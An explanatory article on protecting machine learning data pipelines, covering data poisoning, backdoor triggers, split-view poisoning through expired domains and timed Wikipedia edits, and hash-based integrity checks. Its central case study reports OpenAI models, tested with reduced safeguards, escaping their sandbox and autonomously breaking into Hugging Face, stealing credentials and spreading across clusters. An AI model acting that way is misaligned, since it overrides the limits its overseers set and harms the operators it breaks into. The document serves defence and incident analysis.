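# Securing the data pipeline of a deployed machine learning system: access control, screening of retraining data, and rollback

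## How a deployed model is retrained, and where it can be tampered with

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights are stored in ordinary files and, together with a few settings, determine what the model does with any new input.

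A deployed model is usually updated because its inputs drift away from the original training data, for example when shops change their stock or fraudsters change their methods. This change over time is called data drift when no attacker causes it. The usual remedy is retraining, which means any later training of a deployed model, whether from scratch or from its current weights (fine-tuning). The data pipeline is the chain of systems that collects, stores and prepares data, trains a model on it and deploys the model.

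Much of the new data comes from people the operator does not know, and many employees and programs handle it before the model is retrained on it. Anyone who can change the data, the weights or the settings can change what the system does.

### One night in the pipeline

An online marketplace might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to label each new listing as honest or fraudulent. Buyers can report a listing, and every night the company retrains the classifier on the day's reports.

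*Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, divides machine learning work into data processing, training, testing and deployment. A security analysis needs a finer division, because different people can reach different steps. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) identify 32 stages, with a new stage wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can reach or how they reach it. Eight stages are enough for the marketplace.

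**Collection.** Anyone with an account can add data at this stage. The seller controls the text of the listing, and the buyer who reports it controls the label "fraudulent". One false report does little, but a few hundred from coordinated accounts could teach the classifier to block an honest competitor. An attacker may not need to control the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies only the example and an outside process labels it. Outsiders' data can also carry code that runs on the operator's machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes an intrusion of this kind.

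**Storage.** The reports go into a database. The collection program can write to it, and so can the database administrators and anyone who has their passwords. A change made directly in the database bypasses the reporting form's limits, such as one report per buyer. It can also alter or delete old records, and a fraudulent seller would gain a lot if last month's complaints were deleted. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) counts erasing part of a dataset as manipulation, along with adding false records.

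**Preparation.** Scripts remove duplicates, repair formatting and turn text into numbers. Data engineers can edit these scripts, and the volunteers who maintain the open-source libraries that the scripts use can change the scripts' behavior. One altered line could drop every report about a particular seller without changing the database.

**Training.** The training job reads the prepared data and produces new weights. Machine learning engineers control the code, and the cloud provider controls the machines. If the company starts from a model it obtained elsewhere, that model's supplier has also influenced the new weights. An attacker can compromise the model at this stage even if the data is clean. NIST describes an attack that lowered a model's accuracy on chosen categories by tampering with the randomness used in training, without changing any of the training examples.

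**Testing.** The company scores the new model on examples kept out of training. Anyone who can edit those examples or the passing score can get a bad model approved. If the test examples come from the same user reports as the training data, an attacker's false reports can enter both, and a high score then partly reflects how well the model has learned them. To prevent this, the company can judge new data and new models on a trusted test set, which contains only examples it has verified and keeps out of training.

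**Model registry.** The registry stores each model version with a record of the data and code that produced it. The training job and the release engineers can write to it. An attacker with the same access could replace the approved file with a different model. Banerjee, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, points out that such a swap bypasses every data-level defence.

**Live service.** A server loads the weights and applies settings, such as the score above which it hides a listing. Operations staff and deployment software can change both. If someone raised that score from 0.80 to 0.99, a lot of fraud would get through, even though the model file would still match the one the testers approved.

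**Feedback.** The classifier's decisions then shape the next night's data. A fraudulent listing that the classifier misses and nobody reports counts as honest, and the next version trains on it. Batzolis and colleagues single out this loop as a way for hostile feedback to carry problems from one version into the next. For that reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, asks operators to handle user feedback under the same security standards as training data and to retest the system each time they add feedback. Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself in real time from Twitter conversations in 2016, and according to NIST its users had poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Feedback can also make a model worse without an attacker, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

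### Who does the tampering

The walk through the marketplace turned up four kinds of people who could interfere, and they differ mainly in what they can reach.

An outsider who contributes data has no special access. They submit dishonest reports through the company's ordinary reporting form and usually cannot see what effect each report has. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but a system that retrains on user reports gives every user a little of that control.

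A compromised supplier provides something the operator imports whole, such as a dataset, a software library or a ready-made model. The tampering may have happened months earlier at another company, and the operator's access logs will contain nothing unusual.

An intruder with stolen credentials can do whatever the real owner of the account can do. If the account belongs to a release engineer, that includes replacing the live model.

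An insider, such as an employee with a grievance or a data-labelling contractor who is also being paid by someone else, is authorized to have the same access. Cancelling a password stops an intruder, at least for a while, but an insider makes changes through their own valid account, often as part of ordinary work.

Attackers may also cooperate. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which one party poisons the training data to make another party's later attack on the finished model more effective.

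### What poisoning is for

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker can have one of three goals.

An attacker's crudest aim is to degrade the whole model until it is useless. False reports on thousands of honest listings would do this to the marketplace's model. NIST notes that an attacker who simply attaches wrong labels may need to corrupt a large share of the training set. Wang and Luan (2026) observe in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that each bad record may look ordinary. But the attack lowers the model's accuracy, so an operator who monitors accuracy will usually notice.

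A narrower aim is to change the model's answer on chosen inputs. Here the attacker wants the classifier to pass one fraudulent seller's listings and does not care how it classifies the rest.

The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. During training, the attacker gets listings that contain an odd phrase labelled honest. Any seller who knows the phrase can then use it to get a dishonest listing past the model. A backdoor therefore requires both tampering during training and inserting the trigger later, and it works best when the trigger almost never occurs by accident.

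Average accuracy is a poor guide to these last two, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. Suppose the affected inputs make up a fraction *p* of the test set, and the model's accuracy on them falls from *a* to *b*. Overall accuracy then falls by

*p* × (*a* − *b*).

If ten of 10,000 test listings come from the favoured seller, overall accuracy drops by only 0.1 percentage points when the classifier goes from getting all ten right to getting all ten wrong. With a true accuracy of 95 percent, the score would typically shift by about twice that by chance on a fresh sample of 10,000 listings. With a backdoor, *p* is usually zero because no test listing contains the phrase, so the score need not change at all.

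Experiments support this, though less clearly than the arithmetic does. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned medical data. In the task about drugs, the clean version scored 80.8 percent on MedQA, a standard set of medical questions, and the poisoned version scored 80.2. The study describes the two kinds of model as performing similarly. But on another question set, PubMedQA, the poisoned drug model scored 61.2 percent against 67.7 for the clean one, a gap about three times the margin that chance would normally produce. The poisoned models were fine-tuned only on poisoned samples, a higher proportion than most attackers could achieve. A broad set of tests may therefore catch clumsy poisoning, but a good score on any one of them is weak evidence that a model is clean.

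The same gap weakens a rule of thumb in the NSA guidance that gradual change is more likely to indicate data drift and abrupt change is more likely to indicate an attack. The rule is sensible when an attacker acts quickly, but a backdoor may produce no visible change. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the nervous system, also warns that an intruder could corrupt the retraining loop to degrade safety-critical behaviour gradually, which would look like drift on a chart.

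### Nobody stole it, nobody altered it

In information security, confidentiality means that nobody has seen or copied the data or the weights without permission, while integrity means that nobody has altered them without permission.

Theft of a model and tampering with it can happen separately. In its list of AI risks, Google gives the online leak of Meta's Llama model as an example of theft. Such a leak puts copies in strangers' hands but leaves the owner's file unchanged. In the marketplace example, the attacker changes the classifier through false reports without ever seeing the weights.

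Protection against theft focuses on who can read the model's weights and on outgoing traffic. A company might encrypt the weights, limit who can download them and watch for large transfers. These measures don't check what comes in through the reporting form. They also may not stop an attacker from replacing the model, since a person can have permission to write a file without permission to read it, and the attacker doesn't need to decrypt the old model to swap in a different one. Protection against theft does overlap with protection against tampering when it secures the accounts of privileged staff, because an engineer's stolen login may be as useful for tampering with the model as for stealing it.

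There is some dispute over how much operators should worry about direct changes to the weights. Banerjee ranks them below poisoned training data. Crude edits, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, increase the model's error, and engineers can detect the increase by comparing it with the figures they logged during training, though Banerjee doubts that hurried developers always check. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers made a subtler edit. They changed just 1.1 percent of a language model's weights to plant false medical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts. Engineers who track only the model's error could easily miss such a change, but they would find it by comparing the file with its original.

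### Four kinds of defence

**Restricting access** means giving each person and program only the access its task requires, a rule called least privilege. In the marketplace, the nightly training job could read the prepared data and add a new model version to the registry, but it could not edit the reports or overwrite last week's model. This is most effective against intruders and insiders, and does little to stop the buyer who files false reports, because the buyer's access is legitimate.

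**Screening**, or sanitising, means examining data before training and removing what looks harmful. It is the main defence against outsiders, and it depends on poisoned data looking different from the rest. NIST finds that it works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy.

**Detecting changes** relies on records that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so the operator can detect tampering by comparing the current fingerprint with the one on record. An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded fingerprint, so operators often add a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved that file. Provenance is the wider record of where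 data or a model came from and what people and programs did to it. The NSA guidance combines these in a signed database of training data. Software verifies the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, the operator aborts the run and audits the data.

All of these checks compare the current state of something with an earlier state. If false reports had already influenced the classifier when the company computed the hash, the hash will still match every night.

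**Rollback** means putting an earlier version of a model, dataset or setting back into service. It needs a clean version, produced before any poisoned data or unauthorised change reached it, and a registry good enough to find that version. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* asks organisations whether they have a complete inventory of their models, datasets and related code. A company that answers no may not know which of its old models trained on the bad reports. If the marketplace goes back two weeks, it also loses whatever the classifier had learned about new kinds of fraud since then, and the poisoned reports stay in the database, where the next night's training can use them.

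## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intrusion through the dataset-processing system

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies publish models and datasets for others to download. Many operators build on these files, so an intruder who could alter them would reach all of those operators through a supplier they trust. When a user uploads a dataset, the company's machines open and process it, for example to show visitors the first few rows. In July 2026 an intruder used this processing step to enter Hugging Face's internal systems.

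An uploaded dataset can include a configuration file that specifies where the data is and how to load it. Hugging Face's software had two flaws in how it handled these files. The first let a configuration point to files on the processing machine. The software opened them and returned their contents, which included passwords and access tokens. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a consultancy's summary of the company's findings, the software checked web addresses against an approved list but had no such check for files on its own disk. The second flaw let text in a configuration run as a program on the machine.

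### From one dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, software in which a language model chooses and carries out one action after another. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI then identified the intruder as its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards.

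On 27 July Hugging Face published a follow-up technical report, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* by the security expert Schneier (2026). The company's investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the intruder spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a later correction noted in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It spent the rest setting up on an outside machine and looking for a way in. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

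The worker, the machine that opened the dataset, belonged to a cluster of machines that run programs under shared control software. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the intruder rarely needed another software flaw after the initial break-in and mostly used credentials that the systems were built to accept. The worker could obtain its machine identity from the cloud provider, and the cluster's control software accepted that identity and issued credentials for other services. One of those services had permission to start new programs anywhere in the cluster. The intruder used this permission to start a program with full control of the machine it ran on, and then spread to eleven machines.

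The intruder also read a stored object that held 136 keys. One belonged to a connector that several clusters shared and that had administrator rights because of a set-up error. With that key, the intruder became administrator of two clusters within one second. In its own technical report, OpenAI counts one cluster with administrator-level access and another in which the intruder started a program with access to the host machine. OpenAI also found that the intruder ran code on 41 workers and went from a single worker to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

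Hugging Face found that the intruder opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking skill. The intruder also read an internal database, search records and various service credentials, and OpenAI reports that the intruder downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach warns against measuring the intrusion by the five datasets, since that figure covers only customer content.

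Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the break-in. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder, but trackr.live reports that the system linked them without raising their priority or notifying the on-call staff. The intruder kept working through the weekend, until the security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

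The investigators also used language models to read the logs, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The commercial models they tried first refused because the material looked like an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. The intruder had encoded its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If the company had replaced only those, the rest would have kept working.

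### Limiting what a worker can reach

According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face's team concluded that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but more slowly. The controls that limit such an intrusion are therefore familiar, and most predate AI agents.

**Isolated workers.** An operator can open each outside dataset in a small virtual machine that fetches the dataset, returns the result and shuts down for good. Hugging Face's workers ran inside its production cluster, so an intruder on a worker was already close to valuable systems. The company says it has added "stricter admission controls", which are rules about what programs may start in a cluster. Such rules can block a program that requests full control of its host, and the intruder used a program like that to get out of the worker. The disclosure does not mention moving the workers out of the production cluster.

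Isolation can also fail, because any permitted connection is a possible exit. OpenAI's test environment was isolated, but the models got out through a service the company had provided for downloading software packages. On the compromised workers at Hugging Face, a small program fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped it.

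An outsider's text cannot become a program if the loading software accepts only formats that cannot execute code, such as CSV tables, and reads a configuration as a fixed list of values. These restrictions would have blocked the second flaw but not the first, which required no outside code. The software must also refuse any reference to a file outside the uploaded dataset. Hugging Face says it has closed the routes the intruder used to run code, though it did not announce a general move to code-free formats in its disclosure.

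Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where a program can request the credentials of the machine it runs on. Microsoft points out that AI programs often have legitimate reasons to use this service, so a thief's request looks like routine traffic. But a worker that only opens datasets has little need for the service, so the operator can block it. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the service for the programs in its cluster after the intrusion, which is the clearest case of the company adopting one of these controls.

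Secrets stored in the worker's settings need the same treatment, since the first flaw exposed them directly. If a worker has to open a private dataset, the operator can give it a token that works only for that dataset.

The tokens that the intruder requested for other services were valid for 24 hours, nearly twice as long as it needed to get from the first worker to several clusters. Tokens that expired within minutes would have forced it to keep renewing them, giving monitoring staff more chances to notice. Separate credentials for each cluster would have helped more, because the stolen connector key would then have opened only one cluster. Hugging Face reports that it replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary mentions shorter lifetimes or narrower access for the new credentials.

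Expiry dates offer little protection if an intruder steals the key that signs the tokens, as this one did, because it can then issue itself valid tokens. An operator can keep the signing key in a separate service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. According to trackr.live, this service must also check what it signs, or an intruder can submit forged tokens for signature. Replacing a stolen key also takes time to work, because programs that check tokens may hold the old verification key in memory for hours.

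Read and write access should be granted separately, and an operator worried about tampering should restrict write access most carefully. A worker that prepares previews has to read the dataset and save a preview, but it does not need to edit the dataset or the company's code. At Hugging Face, the intruder obtained a credential that could write to a small number of internal code repositories. OpenAI reports that the intruder modified one of them and opened a draft request to merge the change into the main code, but the change never went into production. According to trackr.live, a rule about what the build system may run stopped malicious edits to the build scripts.

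Hugging Face's controls also blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, so the company already had some separation of rights before July. The disclosure lists no further separation of rights. One common addition is to require a second person to approve every change, which also protects against mistakes and sabotage by employees.

Each system can send its log entries immediately to a separate account that accepts new entries but does not let the sender change or delete old ones. An intruder who takes over a machine can still falsify its later entries, but cannot erase the evidence of how they got in. Someone also has to turn the logs on. trackr.live points out that control logs are off by default on Amazon's managed service for Kubernetes, the cluster software that Hugging Face uses. Even a complete log of requests would not show every stolen key, because an intruder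 with full control of a machine can copy a key already on it without making a request.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's own logs from the outside machine the agent had worked from, and matched them with the platform's logs to reconstruct what happened. The figure of 17,600 therefore counts only the actions investigators could recover, and the true total may be higher. Hugging Face reports that it has since improved detection and alerting, but its disclosure does not cover how it protects its logs from editing.

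### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It made a different claim about its own software, which it said "was verified clean".

"No evidence of tampering" means that investigators found no signs of unauthorised changes. A company that kept no logs could truthfully say this, so the strength of the claim depends on how complete the logs are, whether the intruder could have edited them and how thoroughly the investigators searched them.

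To verify that files are clean, investigators have to compare each one with a trustworthy record from before the intrusion, usually using cryptographic hashes. According to noze, Hugging Face's published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) matched their expected hashes. The summary mentions no such comparison for the public models and datasets. In the report of 27 July, the company wrote more firmly that no others "were affected" beyond the five datasets, but this does not show that it checked each file against an earlier copy.

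The difference exists because Hugging Face publishes its own software and knows which versions it approved, while its users publish the models and datasets and can change them at any time. A changed hash may therefore mean only that the owner uploaded an update. To tell an update from tampering, the company would need a reliable record of who made each change. OpenAI reports that the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Even in a reliable record, a change made through one of those accounts would look as though the owner had made it.

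The intruder did write to public datasets, using them to pass along commands and stolen data. Hugging Face describes these datasets as "attacker-controlled", so its finding seems to refer only to other people's files.

The findings about code and databases are also limited. According to noze's summary, the review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code) or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the modified repository and the draft request. Dubach makes a narrower claim that fits both accounts: no unauthorised change shipped in Hugging Face's software. Dubach also reports that Hugging Face found no writes to the database from the machines it examined, which doesn't rule out writes from other machines. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but noze noted after the report came out that no independent investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's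 conclusions.

A matching hash shows only that the file matches the original at the time of the check. If an intruder replaced a package on Saturday and restored it on Monday, the hash would match on Tuesday, but everyone who downloaded the package on Sunday would have the altered version. The operator needs a history of versions and downloads to rule this out.

The check also has to cover a file's contents, because a name is weak evidence of what the file contains. On OpenAI's own network, the agents got a package store to save their software image under a trusted image's name. Any system that requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any system had run the image, which is a weaker claim than confirming that none had.

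An operator can only verify its files if it made the right records in advance. For the online marketplace and its fraud classifier, they might look like this:

| Item | Record to keep | What it allows after an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A hash of every approved version | Confirming that the live model is the one the testers approved |
| Training data | A dated copy and a hash for each training run | Telling altered old reports from new ones |
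| Preparation and training code | The approved version, with the name of the approver | Finding edits that nobody approved |
| Live settings | A dated copy of each approved configuration | Finding a changed score threshold |
| Trusted test set | A hash and an offline copy | Confirming that the test itself is unchanged |

The records belong in a separate system with different administrators, and any key used to sign the weights must also be inaccessible to the intruder.

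The records must also be older than the intrusion, whose starting date can be hard to establish. Hugging Face traces the intruder's entry into production to 11 July, so a hash recorded on 12 July would be useless as a baseline. But OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site on 26 May, in work it considers unrelated to the intrusion. Keeping several older baselines would help an operator deal with this uncertainty. If the operator has no trustworthy record of a machine's earlier state, it can rebuild the machine from scratch, as Hugging Face did with the compromised machines.

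### Scale AI's public documents

The intruder at Hugging Face had to combine software flaws with stolen credentials, but anyone with a web link could open internal files at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Business Insider found this in June 2025 when it reviewed dozens of the company's Google Docs files. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the files included confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI, and that some were editable.

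Anyone could read the files, which was a failure of confidentiality, but public edit access also put the clients' training data at risk. Suppose one of the editable files contained instructions for the contractors who rate a chatbot's answers. A stranger could change the description of a good answer, and the contractors would unknowingly produce bad ratings. The client would receive the data from its usual supplier with a matching hash, and its own access controls would not have prevented the tampering.

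Press coverage reported no tampering through the open links. To confirm that there was none, Scale AI would have to compare each editable document with an approved copy. The version history in Google Docs would help, although it does not name people who edit through an open link without signing in. Preventing tampering is much easier than investigating it. The company can require contractors to sign in, give them read-only access to the instructions, and allow only the few people who write the instructions to edit them.

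## Web-scale datasets: checking that the data has not changed since it was listed

An operator can hash its own files, but many of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves. Anyone who trains on one has to download the images from the original websites. The curators who compile these datasets publish lists because billions of images are expensive to store and because distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists more than five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes.

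A list records the address of each image, but the content at that address can change. The curator may have seen a photograph of an apple, while someone who downloads the dataset three years later gets whatever the site's current owner has put there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could exploit this cheaply. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different data. They also found a related weakness in datasets that copy sites such as Wikipedia on a known schedule.

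### Expired domains

People rent domain names, usually by the year. If the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what appears at its old addresses. To see how much training data this affected, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it for sale. They left out domains held by resellers, which are often expensive and slow to buy.

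Expired domains hosted 0.29 percent of the images in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and 6.48 percent of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. Older lists are generally more exposed because more owners have let their domains lapse, but new lists can be exposed too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images, because its curators had taken nearly a year to collect them. According to the study's text, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of each of the ten datasets, while its table gives slightly lower minimums of 0.01 to 0.61 percent.

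According to the study, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of a dataset such as LAION-400M for $60 a year, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. The attacker could not change the captions, which are part of the list. To test whether an attack could work by changing only the images, the researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The model gave six of ten target pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter flagged about nine of ten harmless pictures as sexual. Ten targets is a small sample, but the attack used far fewer images than an attacker could control for $60 a year.

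People were still downloading the images on these lists. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error to every image request and logged who sent it. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. The only candidate in one dataset belonged to a reseller that was showing advertisements, and nothing in a sample of several thousand domains from the other looked malicious. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that finding the domains, buying them and preparing the material would probably take more effort than the result was worth. That may explain why they found no attacks, though it is less reassuring if the attacker needs only 1,000 images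 for a specific purpose. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The authors agreed, and replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia does not let developers crawl its live site, so they train on the complete snapshots it publishes. It takes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently.

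At the time of the study, copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach a page. They compared these predictions with 18 months of edit history, in which roughly 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit, and estimated that an attacker could have placed altered text in 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits. They consider their timing assumptions conservative, but expect that editing limits and account blocks would keep an attacker from reaching 6.5 percent. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

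They proposed two defences. The first is to copy the pages in random order, so that an attacker cannot tell when to act. Suppose copying takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours, the average in the study, to undo a bad edit. The chance that the program copies the page during those 2.5 hours is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.10,

so about 90 percent of the altered pages would be clean again, or not yet altered, when the program reached them. This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

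As a second defence, Wikipedia could make a copy, wait a day, and apply the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime before releasing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so about 10 percent would remain after the wait. Neither defence catches an edit that looks fine to a human reader, and both are weaker on pages that few editors watch.

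### How a hash check works

For lists of images, the main defence is a hash of each image. The curator downloads the image when adding it to the list, computes its hash and publishes the hash next to the address and caption. The user's download program later fetches the image, computes its hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Capitalizing the "h" in a text file containing only "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Each hash takes 32 bytes in binary, so hashes for five billion images need about 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the images would take.

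Suppose the marketplace downloads four images from a public list to teach its fraud classifier what ordinary product photographs look like. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| Image | Hash on the list | Hash of the download | What happened at the site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 7c1e | 7c1e | Nothing | Keep |
| Handbag | a93f | 04d2 | The shop made the picture smaller | Discard |
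| Wristwatch | e65b | 5f80 | A new owner of the domain swapped the picture | Discard |
| Lamp | 18aa | none | The page is gone | Missing |

The program compares only the two hashes, so it cannot distinguish the handbag from the wristwatch. It protects the marketplace from the swapped picture but also rejects a good one.

On real data, a strict hash check can reject many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 percent of those still available. The researchers had looked for attacks in this dataset and found none, so nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless.

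A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so it usually stays the same after resizing or recompression. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. An attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check is useful against accidental changes but much less useful against deliberate swaps.

### What the curator saw may already have been bad

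In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and eventually removed 2,236 links, some of which were probably dead by then (LAION, 2024). LAION had computed hashes for the dataset's images in early 2023, so an abuse image that was still online and unchanged since then would have passed the hash check.

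The same hashes helped with the clean-up. Child-protection organisations gave LAION hashes of known abuse images, and LAION compared them with its own without opening any images. This method finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it would not find new poisoned data.

As in the Hugging Face case, the hash also has to be computed before any tampering. LAION assembled its list in 2022 and computed the hashes months later. For the older LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues report that nobody had saved the original image files, so any hash published for it since must come from a later download. If a domain changed hands before that download, the hash check would accept the new owner's picture as the original.

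Someone who can edit the list can also replace the hashes on it. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every entry, which would let users confirm that they had all received the same list.

### Who publishes hashes now

Before the study, only two of its ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, another small set of faces, came with hashes of their images. The researchers examined six popular download programs for each of these two and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. They then contacted the curators of all ten datasets. According to the study, six now come with SHA-256 hashes: the three parts of LAION-5B, LAION-400M, Conceptual Captions 3M and its larger successor, Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

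LAION's account names two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, which are weaker than SHA-256 because attackers can construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker could make one file harmless, get it onto a list, and later swap in the other. Nobody has constructed such a pair for SHA-256.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) included hashes from the start in *DataComp*, a project for comparing ways of choosing training data. Its CommonPool list has 12.8 billion images, each with a SHA-256 hash, and the team cites the Carlini study as the reason. But three other large datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released without hashes after the Carlini study first appeared. LAION-400M's curators made the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

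Lists are still widely used. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, name the LAION and DataComp methods among the main ways to build datasets of billions of images. According to Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Each user then has to fetch the images separately, so the images may differ from one download to the next.

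Some teams check only that a download worked. *Theia* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt a set of 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs. Their program rejected partial files and error pages, and replaced each dead link with another from the list. Those checks would not detect that a new domain owner had substituted a different picture if the file was complete and valid. None of these newer studies repeated the survey of expired domains, so the prices and percentages from 2022 and 2023 remain the best available but may be out of date.

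### Pages that have no reference copy

Language model developers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly two billion web pages each month. Nobody has reviewed those pages, so there is no approved version to hash.

Comment sections are one way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured this exposure in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then put their own text in place of the comments in the saved pages and ran the pages through the cleaning steps of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9 percent of cases, and 5.5 percent of the pages that remained passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

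0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent of pages. That is an estimate for an attacker who tries every page, and it may be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and so did not meet their spam protection. Even so, it is about twice Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent of documents. If someone altered 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, that would affect only about 0.004 percent of the corpus. Small shares still matter, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

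For data like this, Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, an idea the NSA guidance later adopted. This test would stop an attacker who controls only one page. The researchers left the details open, and the test has serious problems.

One problem is that websites are cheap. If a domain costs $10 a year, a rule that requires five sites raises the price of the first fake from $10 to $50, but the same five sites can then support any number of further fakes. Propagandists already run networks of this kind. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language pages from Pravda, a collection of pro-Kremlin sites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A test that treated the network's sites as independent would count one source many times.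 However, the presence of pages in the archive does not prove that a model trained on them. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and DFRLab could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of them.

Comments cause a different problem, because one person can post the same claim on several independent sites. The operator would have to remove the comments before counting sites.

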